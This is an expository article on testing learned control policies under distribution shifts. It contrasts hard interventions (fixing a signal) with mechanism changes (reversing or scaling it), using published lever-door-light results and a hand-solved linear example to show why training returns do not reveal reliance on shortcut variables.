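# Testing learned control policies under near and far shifts: intervening on a variable and changing a mechanism

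## Policies, causal models and shifted tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Training produces a *policy*, the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. A program that acts on a policy is called an *agent*. A policy that does well in its training environment may do poorly elsewhere, so researchers also test policies in environments they have deliberately altered. They may set a variable from outside, as in jamming a gauge at zero, or change the function that produces the variable, as in recalibrating the gauge. Interpreting these tests requires some ideas from both reinforcement learning and the study of cause and effect.

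### A robot that pushes a block

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduces a family of tasks for a simulated robot with three fingers. In one of the simplest, the robot has ten seconds to push a block across the floor to a goal position. The *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the fingers and the block. The *observation* is the information the policy receives, which is either a list of numbers, including the joint positions and the time left, or six camera images, three of the scene and three of the goal. Neither includes the mass of the block. An *action* consists of nine numbers, such as a target position for each of the robot's joints. The *reward* at each time step is the fraction of the goal shape that the block fills.

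An *episode* is one attempt, from when the simulator resets the scene until time runs out. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, so a robot that gets the block into place early and leaves it there gets a higher return than one that does so in the last second. Ahmed and colleagues had no success training with the plain reward alone, and supplied a hand-designed one that also rewards bringing the fingers closer to the block and the block closer to the goal. They still scored the finished policies by the overlap at the end of the episode, so a test can measure a different quantity from the one a policy was trained on.

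The usual mathematical description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states and two functions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of the next state, and earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and over an episode of $H$ steps the return is

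$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Many papers also use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight. Episodes vary by chance, so a policy's score is normally its average return over many episodes. When the agent receives only observations, the policy takes those as input instead of the state, sometimes along with a memory of earlier observations.

### One mechanism per variable

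The transition function treats the state as a whole, so it does not separate the physics of the block from, say, the behaviour of a lamp on the wall. A tester who wants to alter one without altering the other needs a description that separates them.

A *structural causal model* is such a description. In the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, it has variables inside the model, noise variables that come from outside it, a probability distribution over the noise, and one function for each inside variable:

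$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i).$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of variable $i$ (its "parents" in a diagram of arrows) and $u_i$ for the noise. The function is the variable's *mechanism*. The formula uses an arrow instead of an equals sign because the right-hand side produces the left, whereas an ordinary equation can be read in either direction.

Take a stripped-down version of the pushing task, in which the block slides along a line. $X_t$ is its distance from the goal in centimetres, negative on the far side, and $A_t$ is the push. A sensor on the block drives a display beside the table, and $Z_t$ is the number on the display. The model is

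$$
\begin{aligned}
Z_t &\leftarrow X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t} \\
A_t &\leftarrow \pi(X_t, Z_t) \\
R_t &\leftarrow -X_t^2 \\
X_{t+1} &\leftarrow X_t + A_t + \varepsilon_{X,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

The display has no effect on the block or the reward, except through a policy that uses it. The policy is one of the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues treat deploying a policy as replacing the equation that produced the action $A_t$ and leaving every other equation unchanged. In a shifted test, the tester instead keeps the equation for $A_t$ and replaces one of the others.

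When the noise terms are independent of each other, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(v_1, \ldots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i).$$

Each factor is a mechanism in probabilistic form. The display, for example, contributes $P(z_t \mid x_t)$. Probability theory allows other ways of factoring the same distribution, but a change in one mechanism then generally alters more of the factors. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) illustrates this with altitude $A$ and temperature $T$, whose joint distribution can be written as $p(A)\,p(T \mid A)$ or as $p(T)\,p(A \mid T)$. Another country has a different mix of altitudes, but temperature depends on altitude in the same physical way, so only $p(A)$ has to change. In the reversed version, both factors generally change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) generalizes this into the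 hypothesis that small changes in the world tend to affect only a few causal mechanisms. A tester with a simulator does not depend on this hypothesis, because the tester chooses which mechanism to alter.

The notation do(Z = 0) means that someone sets the display to 0 from outside, wherever the block is. This is a *hard intervention*, and it removes the display's dependence on its causes while all other mechanisms stay as they were:

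$$\text{before: } Z_t \leftarrow X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } Z_t \leftarrow 0$$

A *mechanism change*, which many papers call a soft intervention, alters the function that produces the display's number while the number still depends on its causes. A faulty calibration that doubles the distance is an example:

$$\text{before: } Z_t \leftarrow X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } Z_t \leftarrow 2X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}$$

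### Shifts, zero-shot tests and regret

Either alteration produces a *distribution shift*. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define this as a difference between the joint distributions of states, observations, actions and rewards in two situations, for the same policy parameters. The distributions differ only if at least one mechanism has changed. In their example, obstacles move by one cell at every step under a fixed rule. No shift occurs while that rule holds, even though the agent meets a new arrangement each time, but a switch to random or two-cell moves is a shift. Some changes are hard to describe in causal terms. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, mention adding new variables to the environment and selecting which cases enter the data.

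A test is *in distribution* when its episodes come from the same distribution as the training episodes, even if they are new. It is *out of distribution* when they come from a different one. The *CausalWorld* tasks offer two ranges of values for each of many properties. For example, a policy trained on blocks with masses from 0.015 to 0.045, in the simulator's units, is tested out of distribution when the masses run from 0.045 to 0.1. "Near" and "far" describe such a test's distance from training, and they can apply both to interventions on a variable and to changes in a mechanism.

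A *zero-shot test* runs the policy in the altered environment without further training there. Kirk and colleagues also rule out any data from the test environment beforehand. The policy may still have a memory. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies agents that infer hidden properties of the environment from what has happened so far, and still counts the test as zero-shot because nobody retrains them.

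A drop in return after a shift has an obvious ambiguity, since the new environment may simply be harder. *Regret* takes this into account by comparing the policy with the best one for the same environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it for an environment $\theta$ as

$$\text{regret}(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta),$$

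where $V$ is the expected return. Suppose the best possible return falls from 8 to 5 when the block gets heavier, and a policy's return falls from 7 to 4. Its return has dropped by 3, but its regret is 1 in both environments.

### Why a training score does not identify what a policy uses

In the pushing task, the display is a *shortcut variable* because it is correlated with success in training but does not cause it. The position policy pushes the block half the measured distance to the goal, $A_t = -X_t/2$. The display policy uses the number on the display instead, $A_t = -Z_t/2$. The random jostling of the block has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the display's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm.

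Under the position policy, each step halves the distance and adds new noise, so the average squared distance settles at the value $v$ that solves $v = v/4 + 1$, which is 1.333. Under the display policy, the display's error changes the equation to $v = v/4 + 1 + 0.01/4$, which gives 1.337. Over 100 steps after the average settles, the returns average about −133.3 and −133.7, but single-episode returns have a standard deviation of about 24. An evaluator would need thousands of episodes to detect the gap and could not identify its cause from the gap alone.

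Jamming the display at 0 doesn't change the position policy's score, but the display policy stops pushing and the block drifts, so its average squared distance grows by 1 with every step. When the display is doubled instead, the display policy pushes the full distance and the average squared distance falls to 1.0025, which is better than in training. So even when a policy depends entirely on a shortcut variable, changing that variable doesn't always hurt performance.

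*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) uses the condition $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$ to describe a policy that ignores a shortcut. Here $u$ is the feature that should determine the action $a$, and $v$ is the shortcut. In a picking task, $u$ might be the shape and pose of an object and $v$ the texture of the background. But if each value of $u$ comes with only one value of $v$ in training, the condition holds there for every policy, including one that uses only $v$. Checking the condition requires situations with the same $u$ but different $v$.

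A few such situations in the training data may not help much either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. Suppose returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the cheese lies elsewhere in a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner does as well as possible in the usual mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can stop at this policy. The result shows that training permits the corner-seeking policy, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given training run ends up with it.

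Training does sometimes produce a policy of this sort. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) further trained π0, a large robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, on two sets of demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave instruction D with the camera at A, a pairing absent from the demonstrations, the robot carried out C. The success rate on such new pairings was 0.2. It rose to 0.75 after the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, and the reliance on viewpoint disappeared. The policy learned from demonstrations rather than reward, but the difficulty is the same, because a policy that follows the camera viewpoint fits the original data as well as one that follows the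 instruction.

Extra inputs can make a learned policy perform worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a driving example in which two policies learn to copy a human driver, one from the full camera image and one from the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error. The full image includes an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, and the policy that sees it learns to brake only when the light is already on. That policy does badly on the road, while the one trained on the masked image does well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal misidentification.

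How strongly the variables must be correlated before a policy learns the shortcut probably depends on the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to call a tool learned to respond to superficial cues in the prompt. This behavior largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80 percent, though that figure comes from small synthetic datasets.

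The lever-and-door task in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) has much the same structure as the block and its display. Pulling a lever opens a door, an open door brings reward, and a light comes on when the door is open. Caron and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on a simple numerical version of the task. In their training environment, the agents averaged returns of 18.61, 18.64 and 19.06 per episode. The highest return is about 2 percent above the others, and these returns don't indicate which agents depend on the light.

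## One control task under a fixed signal and a reversed signal

Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks then tested their three agents in two altered versions of the lever-and-door task. In the "near" version, they fixed the light signal at zero. In the "far" version, they reversed the relation between the signal and the door. Two of the agents lost 5 and 9 percent of their return in the near test, and 48 and 93 percent in the far one. The tests differ in both the kind of change and its size, so these results don't establish that reversing a signal does more damage than fixing it. In a version of the task simple enough to solve by hand, fixing the signal can easily be the more damaging change.

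### The lever, the door and the light

The light in the lever-and-door story is a shortcut variable, so smashing the bulb would cost nothing to an agent that attends to the door. The numerical version replaces the door with a continuous variable $X_t$ and the light with a signal $Z_t$. The agent sees both, and its action $A_t$ moves $X$. The signal and the reward then follow from $X$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
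A_t &\leftarrow \pi(X_t, Z_t) \\
Z_t &\leftarrow X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t} \\
R_t &\leftarrow 0.1 - 0.1X_t^2 + \varepsilon_{R,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

The reward is highest at $X = 0$, where it averages 0.1 per step. An episode has 200 steps, so an agent that could hold $X$ at exactly 0 would average a return of 20.

The numerical task differs from the story in one way that matters later. A signal fixed at 0 looks like $X = 0$, where reward is highest, whereas a dead light in the story looks like a closed door, where there is no reward.

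### Three ways of training an agent

The first agent learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. SAC trains a critic, which estimates the return that follows an action, and a policy, called the actor, which gradually shifts towards actions with high estimated returns. A bonus for randomness encourages the actor to keep trying different actions. SAC is *model-free*, meaning it does not learn to predict the next state.

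The second agent, MBPO-SAC, adds such a prediction. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) fits a model of the environment to the data collected so far, uses the model to generate extra experience, and trains the actor and critic on it. The aim is to learn from fewer steps in the real environment. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes this extra experience as synthetic action counterfactuals, since the model predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

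The third agent, C-MBPO-SAC, also trains on generated experience, but that experience comes from a causal model. Caron and colleagues' algorithm first infers from the agent's own trajectories which variables directly cause which others. It then fits a mechanism for each variable and simulates the results of hypothetical actions. On this task it correctly inferred that $Z$ causes nothing and that the agent influences $Z$ only through $X$. A model with that structure predicts the reward from $X$ alone.

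Caron and colleagues trained each of the three agents for 100 episodes, or 20,000 steps. All three reached high returns reasonably quickly, and the two that used a model did so sooner. The researchers then ran the policies for 100 episodes in each test environment, without further training.

### The returns

The table gives the average returns of the two agents without a causal model, with 95 percent intervals.

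| Agent | Training conditions | Signal fixed at 0 ("near") | Signal reversed ("far") |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.61 ± 0.04 | 17.64 ± 0.08 | 9.61 ± 0.58 |
| MBPO-SAC | 18.64 ± 0.04 | 16.96 ± 0.12 | 1.30 ± 0.12 |

C-MBPO-SAC averaged a return of 19.06 ± 0.03 in training conditions and 19.05 ± 0.04 with the signal fixed at 0, so fixing the signal made no measurable difference. A policy that ignores $Z$ would also earn the same return under the reversal, because the reversal changes nothing that such a policy responds to.

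If the reward noise averages out to zero, a return of $G$ means that $X^2$ averaged $(20 - G)/20$ over the episode. In training conditions, this average was about 0.07 for both SAC and MBPO-SAC. Fixing the signal made both agents' control of $X$ somewhat looser, raising the average to about 0.12 for SAC and 0.15 for MBPO-SAC. Reversing the signal raised it to about 0.52 for SAC and 0.94 for MBPO-SAC. Under the reversal, the typical distance from the target (the square root of the average) was about 0.72 for SAC and 0.97 for MBPO-SAC, compared with about 0.26 for both in training.

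SAC's interval is more than fourteen times as wide under the reversal as in training conditions, so its results must have varied widely between episodes. MBPO-SAC failed much more consistently. These intervals measure variation between test episodes of a trained policy. They don't measure variation between training runs of the same kind of agent, which matters more for a claim about the algorithms.

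Caron and colleagues attribute MBPO-SAC's larger loss to its relying on the light, $Z$, in two ways. Like SAC, the agent learned from data that wrongly suggest that $Z$ affects the reward. Its model of the reward also takes $Z$ as an input, and they argue that this compounds the error when the agent imagines trajectories under a shift. But the tests ran only the finished policies, without the model, so the model could have done damage only during training. Perhaps it generated situations in which $X$ and $Z$ had drifted apart and rewarded the policy there for bringing $Z$ back to 0, which would have made the policy depend more on $Z$. It seems possible to check this by varying $Z$ while holding $X$ fixed, but the returns alone aren't enough to tell it from an unlucky training run.

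MBPO can also do worse than SAC for reasons unrelated to broken lights. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that it often underperforms SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated movement tasks, despite strong reported results on another collection, OpenAI Gym. They are concerned with generated experience making learning worse in the ordinary environment. In Caron and colleagues' experiment, the two agents did equally well in the ordinary environment, so that problem didn't show up, at least not in the return.

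### Two different changes to the signal

The caption of the figure that reports these results describes both tests as interventions of the form $do(Z_t = z)$. The text of the paper makes clear that only one of them is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{near:} \quad Z_t &\leftarrow 0 \\
\text{far:} \quad Z_t &\leftarrow -X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the near test the signal is fixed at 0 regardless of $X$, so it carries no information and an agent could not learn to use it. In the far test the signal's sign is flipped, but it carries as much information as before, so an agent that could learn during the test might discover the reversal and use the signal perfectly well. "Setting a variable and changing the function that produces it" formally covers the distinction between the near test, which is a hard intervention, and the far test, which is a mechanism change.

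Reversals are a common way to test for shortcuts. *Seeing is not Believing* uses one in a task where a robot lifts a block. In the training environments, a red block always lies on the right and a green block always on the left. The shifted environments swap the sides. A SAC agent failed after the swap, while a modified version called RSC-SAC still succeeded. The relation between color and side flips completely, as in Caron and colleagues' far test, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent handles milder changes.

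The same word can also cover different causal arrangements. One benchmark in *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on models that learn to predict the effects of interventions, has three objects and a single irrelevant variable, which is again a light. Unlike in the door-and-light arrangement, a hidden context drives both the light and the policy that chooses actions, so the two are correlated in training. A harder version has four objects and three irrelevant variables, whose correlation with the action is 0.95 in training and reversed in the test data. Other benchmarks in the paper change the physics instead of the irrelevant variables' correlation, and *Do-JEPA* uses the term "mechanism shift" only for those. By the definition used here, flipping Caron and colleagues' signal is also a mechanism change, since it alters the function that produces $Z$.

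### A linear version that can be solved by hand

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Caron and colleagues' paper. It keeps their signal and their reward, apart from the reward noise, and adds a simple rule for how $X$ moves:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Z_t &\leftarrow X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t} \\
A_t &\leftarrow -(aX_t + bZ_t), \qquad a + b = 1 \\
X_{t+1} &\leftarrow X_t + A_t + \varepsilon_{X,t} \\
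R_t &\leftarrow 0.1 - 0.1X_t^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Both noise terms have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and are independent from step to step. If the third equation gives a value outside $[-1, 1]$, $X$ stops at the nearer limit. The reward at either limit is 0.

The weight $b$ measures how much the policy relies on the signal $Z$. The policy uses only $X$ when $b = 0$ and only $Z$ when $b = 1$. Because the weights sum to 1, every such policy acts to cancel all of $X$ in a single step during training. The comparison below uses policies with $b = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$.

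To see what a change in the signal does, substitute the action into the equation for $X_{t+1}$. In training conditions this gives

$$
X_{t+1} = X_t - aX_t - b(X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}) + \varepsilon_{X,t} = (1 - a - b)X_t + \varepsilon_{X,t} - b\varepsilon_{Z,t}.
$$

The number that multiplies $X_t$ is the *feedback factor*, the share of the current error that carries over to the next step. In training it is $1 - a - b = 0$, so the policy removes the old error and only new noise remains.

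In every condition, the result has the form $X_{t+1} = fX_t + d + \text{noise}$, where $f$ is the feedback factor, $d$ is a constant push and the noise has some variance $s^2$. If $f$ lies between −1 and 1 and $X$ stays clear of the limits, $X$ settles around an average of $m = d/(1-f)$ with a variance of $s^2/(1-f^2)$. The average of $X^2$ is the variance plus $m^2$, so the long-run return over 200 steps is

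$$
G = 200 \times 0.1 \times \left(1 - m^2 - \frac{s^2}{1-f^2}\right) = 20 - 20\left(m^2 + \frac{s^2}{1-f^2}\right).
$$

Under the training conditions, $f = 0$ and $d = 0$. The noise combines $\varepsilon_X$ with $b$ times $\varepsilon_Z$, so its variance is $0.01(1 + b^2)$. For $b = 0.4$, the variance is 0.0116 and the return is $20 - 20 \times 0.0116 = 19.77$. For $b = 0.6$, the variance is 0.0136 and the return is 19.73.

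When the signal is fixed at 0, the action is $-aX_t$, so $X_{t+1} = (1-a)X_t + \varepsilon_{X,t}$, and the feedback factor is $1 - a = b$. The average of $X^2$ is $0.01/(1 - b^2)$, which is $0.01/0.84 = 0.0119$ for $b = 0.4$ and $0.01/0.64 = 0.0156$ for $b = 0.6$. The returns are 19.76 and 19.69, respectively.

**With the signal fixed at 0.8**, the feedback factor is still $b$, but the policy now reacts at every step to an error that doesn't exist, which adds a constant push of $-0.8b$. If the policy with $b = 0.4$ starts at $X = 0$ and we leave out the noise, its first action is $-0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.32$. At $X = -0.32$, the part of the policy that uses $X$ pushes back by 0.192, but the signal still contributes $-0.32$, so $X$ moves to $-0.448$. It comes to rest at $-0.32/(1 - 0.4) = -0.533$, where the two pushes cancel. With the noise included, the average of $X^2$ is $0.2844 + 0.0119 =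 0.2963$, and the return falls to 14.07. For $b = 0.6$, the resting point would be $-0.48/0.4 = -1.2$, which is out of range, so $X$ stays at or near the limit of $-1$ and the formula no longer applies. Allowing for the noise that occasionally moves $X$ off the limit, the return is about 0.6.

Weakening the signal to $0.8X$ changes the mechanism to $Z_t \leftarrow 0.8X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}$ and the feedback factor to $1 - a - 0.8b = 0.2b$. The average of $X^2$ is $0.0116/(1 - 0.08^2) = 0.0117$ for $b = 0.4$ and $0.0136/(1 - 0.12^2) = 0.0138$ for $b = 0.6$. The returns, 19.77 and 19.72 respectively, are almost the same as in training.

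**Signal reversed.** With $Z_t \leftarrow -X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}$, the feedback factor is $1 - a + b = 2b$. For $b = 0.4$ the factor is 0.8, the average of $X^2$ is $0.0116/(1 - 0.64) = 0.0322$, and the return is 19.36. For $b = 0.6$ the factor is 1.2, so errors grow by a fifth at every step. If $X$ is 0.1, the policy makes a correct push of −0.04 in response to $X$ and a wrong push of +0.06 in response to $Z$, which moves $X$ to 0.12. $X$ soon reaches one of the limits and stays there. The long-run return is about 0.1, although an episode that starts at $X = 0$ collects roughly one point more before $X$ reaches the limit.

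| Signal | Feedback factor | Return, $b = 0$ | Return, $b = 0.4$ | Return, $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ + noise (training) | 0 | 19.80 | 19.77 | 19.73 |
| Fixed at 0 | $b$ | 19.80 | 19.76 | 19.69 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | $b$ | 19.80 | 14.07 | about 0.6 |
| $0.8X$ + noise | $0.2b$ | 19.80 | 19.77 | 19.72 |
| $-X$ + noise | $2b$ | 19.80 | 19.36 | about 0.1 |

### Why the training returns look alike

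In training, the two policies' returns differ by 0.04, or 0.2 percent. Relying on the signal lowers the return there only because the signal is slightly noisy. The loss is $0.2b^2$, so even a policy that used only the signal would lose 0.2 compared with one that ignored it.

Without reward noise, 100 episodes would be more than enough to measure this gap, but as in the block-pushing task, we can't tell its cause from its size. A policy that ignores $Z$ but corrects only 93 percent of $X$ at each step would lose even less than these two policies, and none of the changes to the signal would affect it.

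### Fixing the signal at its usual value

Fixing the signal at 0 barely affects either policy, and the reason is that 0 is where the signal normally hovers. In training $X$ stays close to 0, so $Z$ does too, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A policy that sees $Z = 0$ receives a fairly ordinary reading and does nothing drastic. It loses part of its correction, but it also stops reacting to the signal's noise, which offsets some of the loss. What remains is a drop of

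$$
20\left(\frac{0.01}{1-b^2} - 0.01(1+b^2)\right) = \frac{0.2\,b^4}{1-b^2}.
$$

Because of the fourth power, the drop stays tiny until $b$ gets close to 1. It is 0.006 at $b = 0.4$, 0.04 at $b = 0.6$ and 0.69 at $b = 0.9$. In the block-pushing task, jamming the display at 0 exposed the display policy immediately, but that policy used only the display. A policy that also uses the true position keeps correcting itself, so a tester who only sets the signal to 0 could easily approve a policy that gives the signal more than half the weight.

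The damage from fixing the signal depends heavily on the value chosen. For the policy with $b = 0.4$, fixing the signal at $c$ moves the resting point to $-0.667c$ and adds about $8.9c^2$ to the loss compared with fixing it at 0. This equals the extra loss from a complete reversal when $c = 0.21$, only about one and a half standard deviations from the signal's average in training. Fixing the signal at 0.8 lowers the return by 5.70, compared with 0.41 under the reversal.

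This difference is even more pronounced for policies that rely on the signal only slightly. At $b = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.16 when the signal is fixed at 0.8 and less than 0.01 when it is reversed. A reversed signal stays small as long as $X$ does, and a policy that mostly uses $X$ keeps $X$ small. A fixed signal doesn't shrink with $X$, so it keeps pushing in the same direction at every step.

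Replacing the signal with noise falls between fixing it and reversing it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this change, in which features that were correlated with success in training become noise at deployment. Suppose that $Z$ becomes random noise with mean 0 and the same spread as in training, but unrelated to $X$. The feedback factor is again $b$, and the policy also reacts to each meaningless reading. The returns are 19.68 for $b = 0.4$ and 19.42 for $b = 0.6$, which are drops of 0.09 and 0.31, compared with 0.006 and 0.04 when the signal was fixed at 0. Noise is therefore a better probe than a constant 0, even though each individual reading could have appeared in training.

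CausalPPO, the algorithm that *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* proposes for this problem, withholds the spurious features and gives its policy and its estimate of future return only the causally relevant ones. In the linear example this means setting $b = 0$, which gives the constant 19.80 in the table. CausalPPO requires someone to know beforehand which features to withhold, whereas C-MBPO-SAC had to work that out from data. A policy with $b = 0$ is also a useful check on the test, because if its return changes, the tester must have altered something besides the signal.

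### The threshold in a reversal

Under the reversal, errors still shrink when $2b$ is below 1, or $b$ is below 0.5, because the part of the policy that uses $X$ outweighs the misleading part. At $b = 0.5$ the two parts cancel and $X$ wanders, and above 0.5 errors grow. A policy with $b = 0.4$ earns 19.36 under the reversal and one with $b = 0.45$ earns 18.73, so the return is already falling faster as $b$ approaches the threshold. By $b = 0.6$ almost none of the return is left.

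This is why a reversal can make two similar policies look completely different. The policies with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both rely on the signal, so it would be misleading to call the first robust and the second broken. The second relies on the signal enough that this particular change turns its corrections into pushes in the wrong direction. Such large failures are possible because the task is a closed loop, where each action affects the next state. If the tester reset $X$ after every step, errors could not build up, and a policy with $b = 0.6$ would make errors only about 1.5 times as large as one with $b = 0.4$.

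The threshold also depends on the strength of the change. Suppose the signal becomes $kX_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}$, with $k = 1$ in training and $k = -1$ in a full reversal. The feedback factor is then $b(1 - k)$, and errors die out as long as $k$ lies between $1 - 1/b$ and $1 + 1/b$. For $b = 0.4$ this range runs from −1.5 to 3.5, and for $b = 0.6$ from −0.67 to 2.67. The second policy therefore works when the signal is reversed at half strength but fails when it is reversed at full strength. It would also fail if the signal kept its sign and tripled in size. Testing only $k = -1$ would not reveal these ranges, and testing only $k = -0.5$ would wrongly suggest that both policies cope with a full reversal.

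### What the published pair of tests can support

In Caron and colleagues' experiment, fixing the signal at 0 had a clear effect, larger than the linear example with these two weights would suggest. In the linear example with equal noise in $X$ and $Z$, fixing the signal at 0 multiplies the shortfall from 20 by $1/(1 - b^4)$. SAC's shortfall rose from 1.39 to 2.36 and MBPO-SAC's from 1.36 to 3.04, which would correspond to weights of about 0.80 and 0.86. Both are well above 0.5, so in the example both agents would fail almost completely under the reversal. That is roughly what happened to MBPO-SAC, but SAC still earned 9.61. SAC's policy is a neural network and need not respond to the signal in proportion to its size. It might push the wrong way near $X = 0$ and the right way further out, so that $X$ settles at a moderate distance from 0, but this is a guess. The linear example explains how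 such failures can arise, but it shouldn't be taken as a model of these particular agents.

The experiment shows that the two agents without a causal model relied on the signal, and that the causal agent withstood the loss of the signal on this task. It doesn't show whether hard interventions are generally milder than mechanism changes, because the hard intervention used the signal's most ordinary value while the mechanism change completely reversed the relation. Fixing the signal at 0.8 and weakening it to $0.8X$ would have made the hard intervention the larger change and the mechanism change the smaller one. These changes also reverse the ranking in the linear example, where the policy with $b = 0.4$ earns 14.07 under the hard intervention and 19.77 under the mechanism change. A general comparison would need both kinds of change at both sizes, and "Comparing the two kinds of shift in one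 experiment" develops that design.

Neither of the two published tests changes what the agent ought to do. The signal has no effect on $X$ or on the reward, so the best policy in training remains the best when the signal sticks or flips. In the linear example that policy is $A_t = -X_t$. It removes all the error present when it acts, leaving only later noise that no policy could have prevented. Its return is 19.80 in every row of the table, so any drop in another policy's return is an equal rise in that policy's regret. This relies on the policy observing $X$ exactly. If the agent had only noisy observations of $X$, the signal would be a useful second measurement, the best policy in training would give it some weight, and that policy would no longer be the best once the signal broke.

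## Setting a variable and changing the function that produces it

Fixing the signal at 0 and reversing it both change the equation that produces $Z$, but only reversing it keeps $Z$ dependent on $X$. Causal theory defines this difference exactly, but researchers use several conflicting sets of names for it. The same physical change can also count as either kind, depending on which variables the description includes.

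### Replacing one factor

A causal model's joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, and an intervention on a variable replaces that variable's factor. For a hard intervention, Richens and Everitt give the *truncated factorization*:

$$
P(v \mid do(Z = z)) =
\begin{cases}
\prod_{i:\, V_i \neq Z} P(v_i \mid pa_i) & \text{if } v \text{ assigns } z \text{ to } Z \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
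\end{cases}
$$

The factor for $Z$ has dropped out, and every other factor is the same as before. For one step of the linear task, leaving out the reward, this becomes

$$
P(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1} \mid do(Z_t = z)) = P(x_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid x_t, z)\,P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t).
$$

The policy still takes $z$ as an input, so the intervention affects everything downstream of the signal, but not $X_t$, which is upstream. Setting the signal to a value therefore differs from observing the same value. Under the policy with $b = 0.4$ in training conditions, someone who sees a reading of 0.2 should estimate $X_t$ at about 0.11. If a tester sets the signal to 0.2, the average of $X_t$ at that step is still 0.

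A soft intervention puts a new conditional distribution in place of the old one:

$$
P(v; \sigma) = P'(z \mid pa^*_Z) \prod_{i:\, V_i \neq Z} P(v_i \mid pa_i).
$$

Richens and Everitt put a star on $pa^*_Z$ because they allow the variable to gain or lose direct causes, as long as no variable ends up causing itself. In the reversal, the direct cause is still $X$, but the new distribution centers on $-x$ instead of $x$.

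A hard intervention can set a variable at random instead of fixing it at a constant. For example, a coin toss may decide who gets the drug in a trial. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) treats this kind of random assignment as the typical case. Without randomization, age may affect both which treatment people receive and how healthy they are later. The coin toss removes age's effect on treatment, so age can no longer produce a correlation between treatment and health.

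Randomizing helps in the same way when testing a policy. In the linear task, the policy with $b = 0$ ignores the signal, yet its actions correlate with the signal at −0.71 in training because both depend on $X$. Reversing the signal only changes the correlation to +0.71. If the tester draws the signal at random, the correlation disappears for this policy but not for one that uses the signal.

### Changes that keep the dependence

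The simplest mechanism change adds a constant. Schneider, Lorch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling*, a paper on predicting how cells respond to drugs, define this *shift intervention* by

$$
\tilde p(z + \psi \mid x) = p(z \mid x),
$$

which says that every value moves by $\psi$ and keeps its old probability. The "shift" here is a displacement of one variable, which is narrower than a distribution shift. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of raising people's incomes by $10,000 a year. Income still depends on education and family background, whereas assigning everyone an income at random would remove that dependence, besides being expensive and unethical.

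Adding 0.8 to the signal in the linear task is much less harmful than fixing it at 0.8. The policy with $b = 0.4$ again makes an unwarranted push of −0.32 at every step. But the signal still follows $X$, so the policy keeps its full correction, and $X$ settles around −0.32 instead of −0.533. The return is 17.72, compared with 14.07 for the fixed signal. For $b = 0.6$, the return is 15.12 when 0.8 is added and about 0.6 when the signal is fixed.

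Adding random noise also leaves the dependence in place. Richens and Everitt describe it as a mixture of shift interventions of random size. If the extra noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the returns are 19.48 for $b = 0.4$ and 19.08 for $b = 0.6$. The earlier test instead replaced the signal with noise, which was a hard intervention because the signal no longer depended on $X$.

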